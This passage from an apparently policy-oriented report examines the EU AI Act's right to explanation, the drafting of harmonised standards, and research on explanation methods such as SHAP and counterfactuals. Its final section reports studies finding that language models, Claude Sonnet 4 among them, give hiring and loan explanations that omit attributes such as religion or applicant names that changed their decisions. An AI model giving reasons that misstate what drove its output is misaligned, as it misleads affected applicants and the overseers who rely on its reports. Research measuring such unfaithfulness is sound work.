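The GDPR supports the view that a deployer can wait for a request. Its Article 15 also gives a right "to obtain" information, and people exercise it by asking. When the legislature wanted organisations to provide information without being asked, it wrote a duty to inform, as in Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR and Article 26(11) of the AI Act.

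BEUC's proposal that deployers explain every significant decision without being asked goes beyond this. Guidelines could encourage the practice but not require it, though a company that expects hundreds of requests may find it cheaper to include the explanation in the refusal letter. BEUC seems aware that guidelines are limited, since it would explore a change in the law if they prove insufficient.

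A deployer must answer a request for an explanation. The earlier draft gave people only a right to request one. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* ridicules that right, because anyone can already ask Google to pay off their mortgage and Google can ignore the request.

### Trade secrets

How often secrecy becomes a problem depends on what the deployer has to explain. A loan officer's reasons reveal almost nothing about the supplier's model, although the bank may regard its own cut-off as confidential. An account of how the tool weighed the courier's data could reveal more, especially if many applicants compared their letters. Nannini sees a tension throughout the Act between meaningful explanations and providers' intellectual property.

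Article 86 has no counterpart to the GDPR procedure in which an authority or court examines disputed trade secrets. A court hearing a claim under Article 86 could borrow that procedure, and Radtke mentions in-camera inspection, in which the court sees the algorithm but the other side does not. The procedure is harder to transfer to disputes outside court, because a data protection authority deals with individual complaints about access to data, whereas the market surveillance authority that receives a complaint under the AI Act need not rule on the individual case. Secrecy could therefore be a stronger ground for withholding information under Article 86 than under the GDPR, even though Article 86 does not mention it.

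Radtke also suggests that a company could give people limited access to the decision-making tool. The courier could then enter a higher turnover and see whether her score passed 50, without seeing the formula. A bank that licenses its tool from a supplier would need the supplier's agreement, and the supplier would want to limit the number of attempts, because a competitor could reconstruct the model from enough of them.

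### How much the right adds

In April 2024, before *Dun & Bradstreet*, AlgoSoc expected the AI Act's right to explanation to have limited impact. It still found the right worth having, because affected people can get the information directly from whoever made the decision, without starting legal proceedings. Its best example is public benefits, where an algorithm often contributes to a decision that an official then takes. *Dun & Bradstreet* strengthened the GDPR right for automated decisions but not for decisions like these, so the example still holds.

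Other critics question how Article 86 is constructed. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), by Jacopo Dirutigliano and Davide Baldini, credits it with innovative potential but finds structural weaknesses, particularly in enforceability and accountability. As its title suggests, *A grand entrance without a blueprint* (2024), by Nnawuchi and George, criticises the lack of a detailed plan. Guidelines could fix some of these problems, for example by setting out what counts as a sufficient answer to someone refused a loan.

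*An Uninterpretable Right*, a conference paper, calls rights to explanation a reassuring but ultimately misleading response to a deep mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. No guideline would answer this objection. It is a serious problem for BEUC's reading, which needs deployers to explain how a system reached a specific outcome. If the system did not reason in a way that a lawyer would recognise, a list of reasons for the courier's 44 may mislead her. The objection applies less to Grozdanovski's reading, because a loan officer does have reasons that a lawyer would recognise. But an officer who has learned to trust the tool may pass on whatever reasons it displays, in which case her explanation is no better than those reasons.

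## Technical standards and official guidance

If a loan officer simply passes on the reasons on her screen, the explanation depends largely on what the software company built, and the Act sets no threshold for that. EU product law usually leaves such details to harmonised standards, technical documents that private standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The standards on logging, transparency and human oversight are still drafts. They apply to providers, such as the software company, so they could change what the officer sees, but they do not cover what the bank has to tell the applicant.

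### From the Commission's request to legal effect

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission describes how this works for the AI Act in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about maladministration in EU institutions.

Article 40 obliges the Commission to request standards for all the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15. The Commission made a first request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025. A presentation published by the Council of the EU shows that the deadline moved from April 2025 to August 2026. The requests went to CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies for general and electrotechnical standards. Their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), founded in June 2021, drafts the standards.

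Experts join JTC 21 through national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. When a working group finishes a draft, it sends it to the Commission and then opens a public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to a national body, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), co-produced by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). The national bodies also vote, and approval requires enough of them in favour, representing a large enough share of the population. The draft on quality management met neither threshold in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

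A second, formal vote normally follows the enquiry. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that AI standards could skip this vote if the enquiry succeeded. The comments then have to wait for the next version of the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure.

The Commission's AI Office then assesses the finished standard with help from the Commission's in-house science service, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should be consistent with EU law and avoid interpreting legal requirements. It should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of a product, not a company's competence or resources.

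If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. Only this citation triggers the presumption under Article 40 that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Publication by CEN and CENELEC is not enough. For example, Digital Policy Alert gives 12 July 2026 as the adoption date of the quality management standard, EN 18286, and 14 October as its entry into force, but neither date triggers the presumption.

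Under Article 41, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. It may do so only if the Official Journal cites no suitable standard and none is likely within a reasonable time. Common specifications create the same presumption, and a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

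The standards on transparency and oversight missed the August 2026 deadline, so the Commission could probably argue that it may now use Article 41. It told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage" but might issue guidance to fill the gap, and that it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. It was answering questions from September 2025, so its plans may have changed.

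### What a provider gains by following a standard

Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. A provider can meet Article 13 in another way that works, but Annex IV then requires it to describe its solution in detail in the technical documentation. For the biometric systems in Annex III, a provider that has not fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications must also have a notified body assess its compliance rather than assess it itself. This requirement does not apply to credit scoring and recruitment tools.

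The presumption is most useful in a dispute because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it shifts the burden of proof onto public authorities. The hospital group's recruitment tool, for example, ranked one nurse 212th without giving the recruiter any reasons. Today, the software company would have to show that a recruiter can interpret such a rank. If it had followed a cited standard on transparency, an authority would have to show that the tool still does not meet the requirement. There is no agreed measure of how well a recruiter must be able to interpret a rank, so who bears the burden of proof could decide the case.

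An authority can still rebut the presumption. Article 79 lists shortcomings in a harmonised standard as a possible reason why a system fails to comply. Article 82 lets authorities act even against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. The European Parliament and Member States can also object to a cited standard, after which the Commission may restrict or withdraw the citation.

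A standard also does not settle what the law means. If the transparency standard required only a guide to the score's scale, the Court of Justice could still hold that deployers cannot interpret an output without the reasons for it. The presumption of conformity would protect the software company until such a ruling, which may take several years.

### What the European drafts contain on interpreting outputs

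Until February 2026, a single draft, prEN 18229-1, covered logging, transparency and human oversight. JTC 21 has since split it, so Part 1 now covers only logging, Part 2 transparency and Part 3 human oversight. In March 2026, the Serbian standards institute's entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026), still had transparency and human oversight together in Part 3. Older guidance that cites "prEN 18229-1" for all three topics is out of date, and "Part 2" in older documents means a draft on accuracy and robustness.

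Part 2 matters most for Article 13. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, it covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on transparency. It is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and is "not specific to any particular sector". Schnurr argues that standards or guidelines should identify, sector by sector, which uses need output-level explanations. Because Part 2 has to suit exam marking, credit scoring and medical devices, it will probably instead tell providers how to work out what their customers need, and leave them to decide whether that includes reasons for each output.

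The table of contents for Part 3 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a clause called "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools". It has two subsections, one on support for "designated persons" (the people who oversee the system) and one on training material for them. The heading closely follows the wording of Article 14, and could cover either a key to the score's scale or a list of the inputs that lowered the score. The clause is about a page long at most, while the one on remote biometric identification is more than two. A short clause can still set strict requirements, but a page leaves little room to specify which kinds of system need which kinds of explanation.

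The same draft has a clause on testing for automation bias. Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of this bias, so a testing requirement could be more demanding. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) expects such tests to range from simple checklists to experiments, and gives as a possible checklist item that the overseer has been made aware of a tendency to overtrust the system. For the scoring tool, an experiment might instead insert some wrong scores and count how many of them the loan officers notice, with and without a list of reasons on the screen. This would be much better evidence than a ticked box that officers can interpret an output, though it would cost the software company more.

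Part 1, on logging, serves a different purpose. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system was working as sold and within its intended purpose. The definition does not mention deployers or affected people. A log could meet it by showing that the approved version of the scoring tool ran normally on the day it returned 41, without preserving the information needed to find out why it returned that score.

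The draft is more helpful on how long logs must last. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, even if the affected person is unaware of it. A rejected applicant who learns years later that a tool disadvantaged women might therefore still find a record, if the provider had identified discrimination as a possible irreversible harm.

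Part 1 went to public enquiry on 28 May 2026, and CEN forecasts publication on 30 May 2027. The German enquiry on Part 3 ran until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. Even if Part 1 appears on time, the Commission will have only about six months to assess and cite it before the rules for Annex III systems apply on 2 December 2027.

### The international standards behind them

The European drafts are partly based on international ones. Smith's *AI regulation, standards and reality* describes a two-layer system in which the international body ISO writes the technical specification and CEN adds what European law needs. ISO and CEN have shared work in this way since 1991 to avoid writing the same standard twice. In one of Smith's clearest examples, prEN 18229-1 incorporates ISO/IEC 24970, an international draft on the logging of AI systems. That draft is forecast to be published on 14 June 2027,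 two weeks after the European standard that depends on it.

The most relevant international document on explaining outputs is ISO/IEC TS 6254. According to the title given in Mishcon de Reya's *Principle 2 Appropriate Transparency and Explainability*, it covers "objectives and approaches for explainability of ML models and AI Systems" (ML is machine learning). TS stands for technical specification, which ISO uses when a field is still developing or its members cannot yet agree on a full standard. A provider can use the document to choose an explanation method that suits a particular audience, but it does not settle whether a bank's supplier has to use one.

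ISO/IEC 12792, the transparency taxonomy of AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2025), has a firmer status because CEN and CENELEC have adopted it as a European standard. It gives companies common names for the kinds of information they might disclose, which makes different suppliers' documents easier to compare. It cannot determine how much disclosure is sufficient under Article 13. Part 1 of the European framework does not make the content of either of these two documents binding on its users.

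| Document | Subject | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry from 28 May 2026; publication forecast for 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Now separate from logging and human oversight |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German enquiry ended on 7 October 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging (international) | Enquiry from 20 November 2025; publication forecast for 14 June 2027 |
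| EN ISO/IEC 12792 | Taxonomy of transparency (international) | Published in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC DIS 42105 | Guidance on human oversight (international) | Final ballot until 19 February 2026 |

An international standard creates a presumption of conformity with the Act only if the Commission cites a European version for that purpose, which it does not do automatically. The Commission has already found ISO/IEC 42001, a popular standard for managing AI in organisations, unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management, because "risk" means something fundamentally different in the standard and in the Act. A software company with an ISO certificate may have a well-run development process, but the certificate is not evidence that a loan officer can interpret the scores its software produces.

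### Why Article 86 stays outside the standards

Article 40's presumption of conformity covers high-risk systems and the requirements for them. Article 86 concerns a deployer's decision, so even a perfect standard for scoring tools would not create a presumption that a bank's refusal letters are adequate. The Commission's summary of its request to CEN and CENELEC lists Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43. The list may be incomplete, because JTC 21 is also writing a standard on risk management, which Article 9 covers. Article 86 would still fit poorly among these provisions, because the Commission's checklist calls for requirements on the product, while much of a good refusal letter depends on the bank's lending rules and its officer's reasoning.

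CEN and CENELEC could still write a standard on how to explain decisions to customers. Banks might find it useful, and a court might treat it as evidence of good practice, but it would have no special status under Article 40.

The drafts could nevertheless affect applicants a great deal. If the oversight standard requires reasons for each output, most suppliers will build them in, and the bank can pass them on to applicants. If the standard requires only a guide to the scoring scale and a few warnings, the supplier is presumed to comply with the Act, but the bank still has to answer the applicant. The bank could require reasons for each score in its contract with the supplier, but a small lender that buys a standard product may not have the bargaining power.

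### Guidelines from the Commission and national authorities

Article 96 requires the Commission to publish guidelines on the practical implementation of the Act, "in particular" on these subjects:

- the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and the responsibilities along the supply chain in Article 25;
- prohibited practices;
- substantial modification of a system;
- disclosure under Article 50;
- the relationship between the Act and other EU laws;
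- the definition of an AI system.

Article 86 is not among the topics for Commission guidelines listed in Article 96(1), but the words "in particular" show that the list is not exhaustive. The Commission may therefore issue the guidelines on the right to explanation that BEUC has called for, but it does not have to. The listed item on other EU laws comes closest to requiring them, because companies need to know where the GDPR's requirements end and those of Article 86 begin.

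The existing documents do not fill this gap. The May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems cover classification under Article 6, which affects who has a right to an explanation but not what the explanation must contain. The guidelines on Article 50 cover only the disclosure of AI use.

Guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 could do more for output-level explanations than any standard. Their purpose is to interpret legal requirements, which standards bodies should avoid doing under the checklist. The Commission could state whether a loan officer who knows a score's scale but not the reasons for it can "interpret" the score within the meaning of Article 13, and leave JTC 21 to specify how a provider tests this. Guidelines would not bind the Court of Justice or create a presumption of conformity, but an authority would find it awkward to fine a company that had followed them.

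Some national authorities have already issued their own guidance. Spain's AI supervisory agency published a guideline on human oversight, dated 10 December 2025, with practical recommendations for the period before harmonised standards exist, and planned to update it once the Digital Omnibus became law (AESIA, 2025). The guideline singles out the old combined version of prEN 18229-1 as a technical reference, so the draft was already influencing official advice before its public enquiry had begun.

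### Who should decide how much explanation is enough

Leaving these choices to standards bodies has practical advantages. It preserves the flexibility that Schnurr values, and revising a standard takes much less time than amending the Act. Engineers also know which explanation methods work and what they cost. The European Commission considers it reasonable for industry to play a central role in writing standards because companies are their main users.

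In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, make consultants disclose their clients, and give the public access to minutes and working documents. It relied on *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment in which the Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and argued that people who write law should be publicly known.

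The Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This figure comes from a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group, and 146 of 195 eligible participants responded. ETUC warns that the sample may not be representative. The figure also does not resolve the complaint about consultants, because an "independent" expert may have clients among the large companies. The Commission could not check experts' affiliations because the platform it has access to shows only which national body appointed each expert. A code of conduct also restricts what participants may reveal about each other's identity and affiliation.

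Consumer and worker organisations take part in standardisation. The consumer body ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and an organisation for small businesses leads the group on risk and quality management. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions' confederation €366,000 for their work on all standards, not only those for AI. But the Commission acknowledges that such organisations struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a shortage of expertise. These difficulties are a legal as well as a political concern, because Article 40 requires those involved in standardisation to ensure a balanced representation of interests.

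The other main complaint is about access to the texts. DIN sells the draft on human oversight from €105.20. OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) calls such costs "unjustifiable" in a section heading and links them to the Malamud case, named after the founder of the non-profit Public.Resource.Org. In March 2024, the Court of Justice found in that case that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law.

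The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards once the Official Journal cites them. It says it need not disclose drafts, because they have no legal effect and releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Disclosure after citation answers much of the paywall objection for an applicant who wants to know in 2028 which rules a scoring tool had to meet. It is less useful to people who want to influence those rules while they can still change. Part 1 also makes other standards binding by reference, including the international standard on logging, so someone who can read only Part 1 will not know everything it requires.

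The objection about value judgements is harder to answer. Suppose a list of reasons helps loan officers catch 30 more wrong scores in every thousand but makes the tool slower and slightly less accurate. Whether a supplier must include the list depends on how much an unjustified refusal matters compared with speed and accuracy, and technical expertise does not settle that. The checklist adds to the difficulty because it requires standards to be objectively verifiable and not to interpret the law, but a committee cannot make "sufficiently transparent" verifiable without deciding how much transparency is sufficient.

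The Commission has real checks on the committee. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work as observers, and it may refuse to cite a standard that neglects fundamental rights or replace it with common specifications. The European Ombudsman, in her letter opening the inquiry, stressed that the Commission must verify that a standard satisfies the legal requirements it is supposed to cover. However, the Commission also states that it may not interfere with technical content as long as a standard meets its legal objectives, and the number of wrong scores an officer should be able to catch could easily be treated as technical content.

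The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026, when the European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration by the Commission. Two days later, she published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), whose title indicates that she nevertheless asked the Commission to improve transparency around the standards bodies' work on AI. The request comes late for the drafts on logging and oversight, whose public enquiries opened months earlier, but it could still affect the next edition and how the committee handles the comments.

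## What explanation methods can deliver: technical and experimental evidence

A standard or a court can usefully demand reasons for every output only if some method produces reasons that are true and usable. Nannini's reading of Article 13 depends on such a method existing, as does BEUC's view that deployers should explain how someone's data led to a specific outcome. Most of the research that tests whether one exists dates from 2025 and 2026. Much of it is discouraging, but it counts more against some readings of the Act than others.

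### Counterfactuals and SHAP

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017. Strictly, a counterfactual is the case most similar to the original that gets a different result. In practice, a program alters the inputs until the result changes, so it finds a small change but not necessarily the smallest. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) also describes semi-factual explanations, which identify facts that made no difference. For example, the woman whose car loan the bank refused might learn that a higher income would not have helped.

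SHAP, a method inspired by game theory, splits a prediction into one contribution per feature (an input such as income) plus a baseline, which is the model's average prediction:

> f(x) = E[f(X)] + Φ₁(x) + Φ₂(x) + … + Φ_d(x)

Here f(x) is the person's score, E[f(X)] is the average score, and each Φ is the contribution of one of the d features. The contribution of feature j is:

> Φⱼ(x) = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

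The sum runs over every set S of the other features. The term v(S) is the model's average score when the features in S have this person's values and the rest vary as they do among people in general. The last bracket is the change in that average when feature j also takes this person's value. The fraction weights these changes so that every possible order of adding the features counts equally.

Suppose the bank's scoring tool used only two features, payment history and existing debts, and gave these averages:

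| Features fixed at the applicant's values | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Payment history | 50 |
| Debts | 53 |
| Both | 41 |

Adding her payment history first lowers the average by 10 points, and adding it after her debts lowers it by 12, so its contribution is the mean of the two, −11. The same calculation gives −8 for her debts, and 60 − 11 − 8 equals her score of 41.

But without her two missed payments she would have scored 58, which is 17 points higher, while SHAP attributes only 11 points to them. Both numbers are correct. SHAP compares her with applicants in general, some of whom have also missed payments, while the counterfactual compares her score with the one she would have had if she had paid on time. A loan officer who told her that the missed payments lowered her score by 11 points would be misreading the SHAP figure.

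### Why saving $14,000 might not be enough

Counterfactuals are easier to understand, but people can read too much into them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* gives the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year, has $4,000 in her account and applies for a loan. The bank refuses and tells her to increase her balance to $14,000 and reapply. She works out that if her salary rises to $55,000, she can save $5,000 a year and reach the target at 34.

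The bank's statement may be accurate and her plan may still fail. The bank has checked one case, a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $14,000. When she reapplies, she will be 34 and earn $55,000, a case the bank has not checked. Her plan works only if the counterfactual is stable, meaning that the model approves everyone within some range of values around it. If the model approves 32-year-olds with $14,000 but refuses 34-year-olds with the same balance, it will refuse her after two years of saving.

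She probably also assumes that saving more than $14,000 cannot hurt her application. This assumption, called monotonicity, can also fail. A random forest, a common model that combines many decision trees, can have such a jagged boundary between approval and refusal that it approves her at $14,000 and refuses her at $15,000. The paper concedes that a bank is unlikely to use such a model. But even if the bank is acting in good faith, the applicant cannot tell from the explanation whether its model behaves this way.

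Instability would matter less if the car loan applicant were trying to correct a mistake. Suppose the bank had recorded two payments as late when she made them on time. The counterfactual score of 58 would then be the score for her true record, and it would not matter how the tool treats slightly different people. Article 86 grants an explanation of a past decision and does not mention advice for the next application, so instability weakens the legal case for counterfactuals less than the case for using them in financial planning.

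Other grounds for challenging a decision are harder to find in a counterfactual. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, where people change their own situation to get a better result, from contestation, where they try to get the decision reversed. It gives the example of someone whom a lender rejected for living in a neighbourhood with high default rates. The paper finds counterfactuals and two other common methods of limited value for contesting decisions. One reason is that the lender could truthfully tell this applicant that more savings would have been enough, and never mention the neighbourhood.

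*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues more optimistically that extra procedural support could make counterfactuals better suited to this purpose. The GDPR provides some such support for automated decisions, including human review, but Article 86 provides none. This is a further reason to doubt that one counterfactual sentence is always enough, a question that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* left open.

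### When an explanation is informative

The problem with the savings advice is an example of a more general result. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what a person can conclude about a model from an explanation of one output. The paper, revised in November 2026, was originally titled *Informative post-hoc explanations only exist for simple functions*, which states the conclusion more bluntly.

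Their definition starts from what the recipient already knows, for instance that the model is a decision tree. Many different trees would give her the same score, and the definition calls this set F_predict. Some of those trees would have come with a different explanation, so she can cross them off, which leaves the smaller set F_explain. Now take a random sample S of other applicants. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that the remaining trees can no longer produce every combination of results on S that was possible before:

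> P( F_explain restricted to S ⊊ F_predict restricted to S ) > 0

This is a low standard, because an explanation only has to rule out one pattern of results. Common methods still fail to meet it when the recipient knows nothing about how complex the model is.

| Method | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (how fast the score changes as each input changes slightly) | Differentiable functions in general | Functions whose gradient is limited and cannot change abruptly |
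| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor (an if-then rule that holds for a stated share of cases) | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees of limited depth, or of any depth if the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual found by a search program | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that is provably the nearest | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth; continuous and differentiable functions |

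The proofs rely on the flexibility of complex models. A decision tree of unlimited depth can give one tiny group of people any result without changing its results for anyone else. An explanation of one applicant's score therefore puts no firm limit on the next applicant's result, and neither does any finite number of such explanations. The provably nearest counterfactual is an exception because it guarantees that every case closer to the applicant's than the counterfactual has the same result as the applicant's, but the search programs that companies use do not offer that guarantee.

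The result has limits that matter for the law. It covers data in tables, such as loan files, but not free text. It counts only what a recipient can rule out with certainty, although a loan officer might reasonably learn something from what is merely probable. Günther and colleagues leave learning from probabilities to future research and accept that uninformative explanations can still help engineers find bugs. An explanation can also fail their test and still be useful to the applicant, as with the corrected payment record. Knowing the result for one exact case excludes nothing about other people, but it may be all the applicant needs.

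The result weakens the idea that a provider can make a complex model transparent under Article 13 by adding a SHAP chart to the results screen. It also supports providers who argue, under Article 8, that the state of the art does not yet include a reliable explanation method for such models. The Act could still require output-level explanations, since a provider could meet such a duty by using a simpler model or by giving the recipient more than the bare explanation.

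Grozdanovski's reading of Article 86 is hardly affected, because a loan officer who has to explain why she followed a low score can do so without knowing how the tool would have treated anyone else.

### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, which shares several authors with the informativeness paper, proposes adding a card to ordinary explanations to supply the missing information. The card states how far the explanation holds and which conclusions a reader may draw from it. The provider determines both by running further tests on the model with inputs similar to the person's.

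The sample card for a loan refusal uses a decision tree trained on old German credit data. It advises an applicant without savings to save 100 Deutschmarks, and adds that:

- the advice holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account;
- housing and other credits make no difference;
- a change of job or in the number of dependants may alter the result;
- the tree refuses similar applicants for the same reason if they are under 26.5 years old, have no checking account and have saved less than 100 marks.

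The card makes the counterfactual informative in the mathematical sense because it guarantees that the advice works throughout a region. It also reveals more than the advice alone. An applicant who reads that the explanation covers people under 26.5 might well ask what part age played in the decision.

SHAP needs a more technical card. In the paper's medical example, a 43-year-old patient's age contributes −0.22 to a prediction of heart disease, and older patients have higher values. A doctor might wrongly conclude that the predicted risk rises with age, when for some patients it falls because the contributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can change with age too. The card therefore plots how much the prediction changes when only age changes. If the range of these changes is very wide, the doctor can see that the SHAP values are a poor guide.

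According to the paper, cards could help providers meet Article 13 and give deployers material for an explanation under Article 86. These claims are modest and consistent with the Act's text. A card about a score does not include the bank's cut-off or its officer's worries about a job contract, so it could supply only part of an explanation of the decision.

Nobody has yet shown that cards work for their intended readers, and the paper leaves user studies to future work. Each method and use also needs its own card. Suppliers may be reluctant to offer cards, because a company with a very complex model might have to state that its advice holds only if the applicant's income stays within $200 of its current level.

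### Whether reasons help people catch wrong outputs

Recent experiments give little support to the claim that overseers cannot reliably spot wrong outputs without being given reasons for them, which is the best argument for output-level explanations under Article 14.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without a written rationale. Adding the rationale slightly increased how often participants relied on the advice appropriately, by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave a single combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it split its advice into parts. The improvement did not come from catching more errors, since participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without a rationale and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Splitting the advice into parts, which also gave participants more detail, measurably reduced how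 often they overrode it when it was wrong.

The study's margin of error does not rule out a modest effect in either direction. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), which varied how persuasively a language model explained its predictions, also found no meaningful improvement in people's average accuracy. Participants relied on the predictions more when they came with explanations, and their reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as their reliance on correct ones. Persuasive explanations also made people slower. The paper cites an earlier meta-analysis that found that explanations based on features or rules often provide no benefit over the prediction alone.

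*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) shows participants the prediction and its explanation in separate stages to measure what each adds, and concludes that the effectiveness of AI support depends on the task. A supplier of recruitment software therefore cannot rely on a favourable result from medicine. It could compare several kinds of explanation in its own experiment, as *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) suggests.

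These findings weaken the strongest part of Nannini's reading. If a list of reasons does not help a recruiter notice that the tool misread a nurse's application, it is harder to argue that Article 14 implicitly requires the list. The article's wording limits this objection, because it requires that overseers *be enabled* to interpret and override outputs, not that they succeed at a certain rate. A provider might therefore have to supply reasons even if most overseers use them badly.

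Human oversight without explanations may not work well either. This is a problem for the opposing reading, held by Panigutti and colleagues, that the Act can rely on documentation and human oversight instead of explanations. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission's research centre, reports an experiment in which 1,411 HR and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. The fair system reduced gender bias, so changing the software did more than relying on human oversight.

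Neither result is strong evidence against the right in Article 86, because the participants were deciding about other people and had little at stake. A woman who reads the reasons for her own refusal knows whether she missed the payments, and she has a strong incentive to check the reasons.

### Whether language models give their real reasons

Recruiters increasingly use large language models to screen applications, and these models can produce a fluent explanation for any result. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes hiring tools that extract skills and employment histories from CVs and assess candidates against qualifications that a recruiter has approved. The hospital group's ranking tool could easily add a paragraph on why a nurse came 212th, but it is hard to know whether that paragraph would be faithful, meaning that it reflects the factors that produced the rank.

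*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit factors that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite factors that did not. In its example, a model compares a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and gives the woman a 74% chance of being more qualified. An explanation that mentioned only her problem-solving skills would be incomplete if her age or sex had also influenced the answer.

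In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models for omissions of this kind, using 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Another model wrote paired versions of each application that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's name or the formality of the writing. The researchers counted an attribute as an unstated influence if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions and the tested model cited it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

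Such influences appeared in all seven models, mostly with effects of two to six percentage points. In the hiring task, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people. In the loan task, two models approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, approved applicants 3.7 points more often if a sentence in the file linked them to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the sentence changed the result. In one of these cases, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version of the file and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

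The companies have since replaced most of these models, and Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. The finding is still a problem for BEUC's reading of Article 86, because a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know about the factors that the models left out. The GDPR standard of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is just as hard to meet with a text that omits these factors.

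Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide the best evidence on the other side. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Using 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, they had other models make that prediction first without and then with the explanation. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

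> gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts correctly 80% of the time without an explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 25%, because the error rate falls by a quarter, from 20% to 15%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some access to their own decision criteria. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led every observer to the wrong prediction.

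The two papers are compatible because a model's stated reasons can be a fair guide to most of its decisions and still omit an attribute that changes the outcome in one in thirty. For a recruiter who wants a rough idea of how the tool works, average accuracy matters most. But an applicant can ask only about her own case, and she cannot know whether her explanation is misleading. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had already found that faithfulness varies with the model and the dataset, so a supplier would have to test its own product.

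Unfaithful reasons can still be useful if someone can check them. Language models often justify rejecting a candidate by naming something the candidate lacks. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested such reasons in small open models, using quiz questions about films and people, not job applicants. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile contained what the model had said was missing. In the largest comparison that kept the original models and four options, adding a fact that really was missing changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The effect did not appear reliably in the other comparisons.

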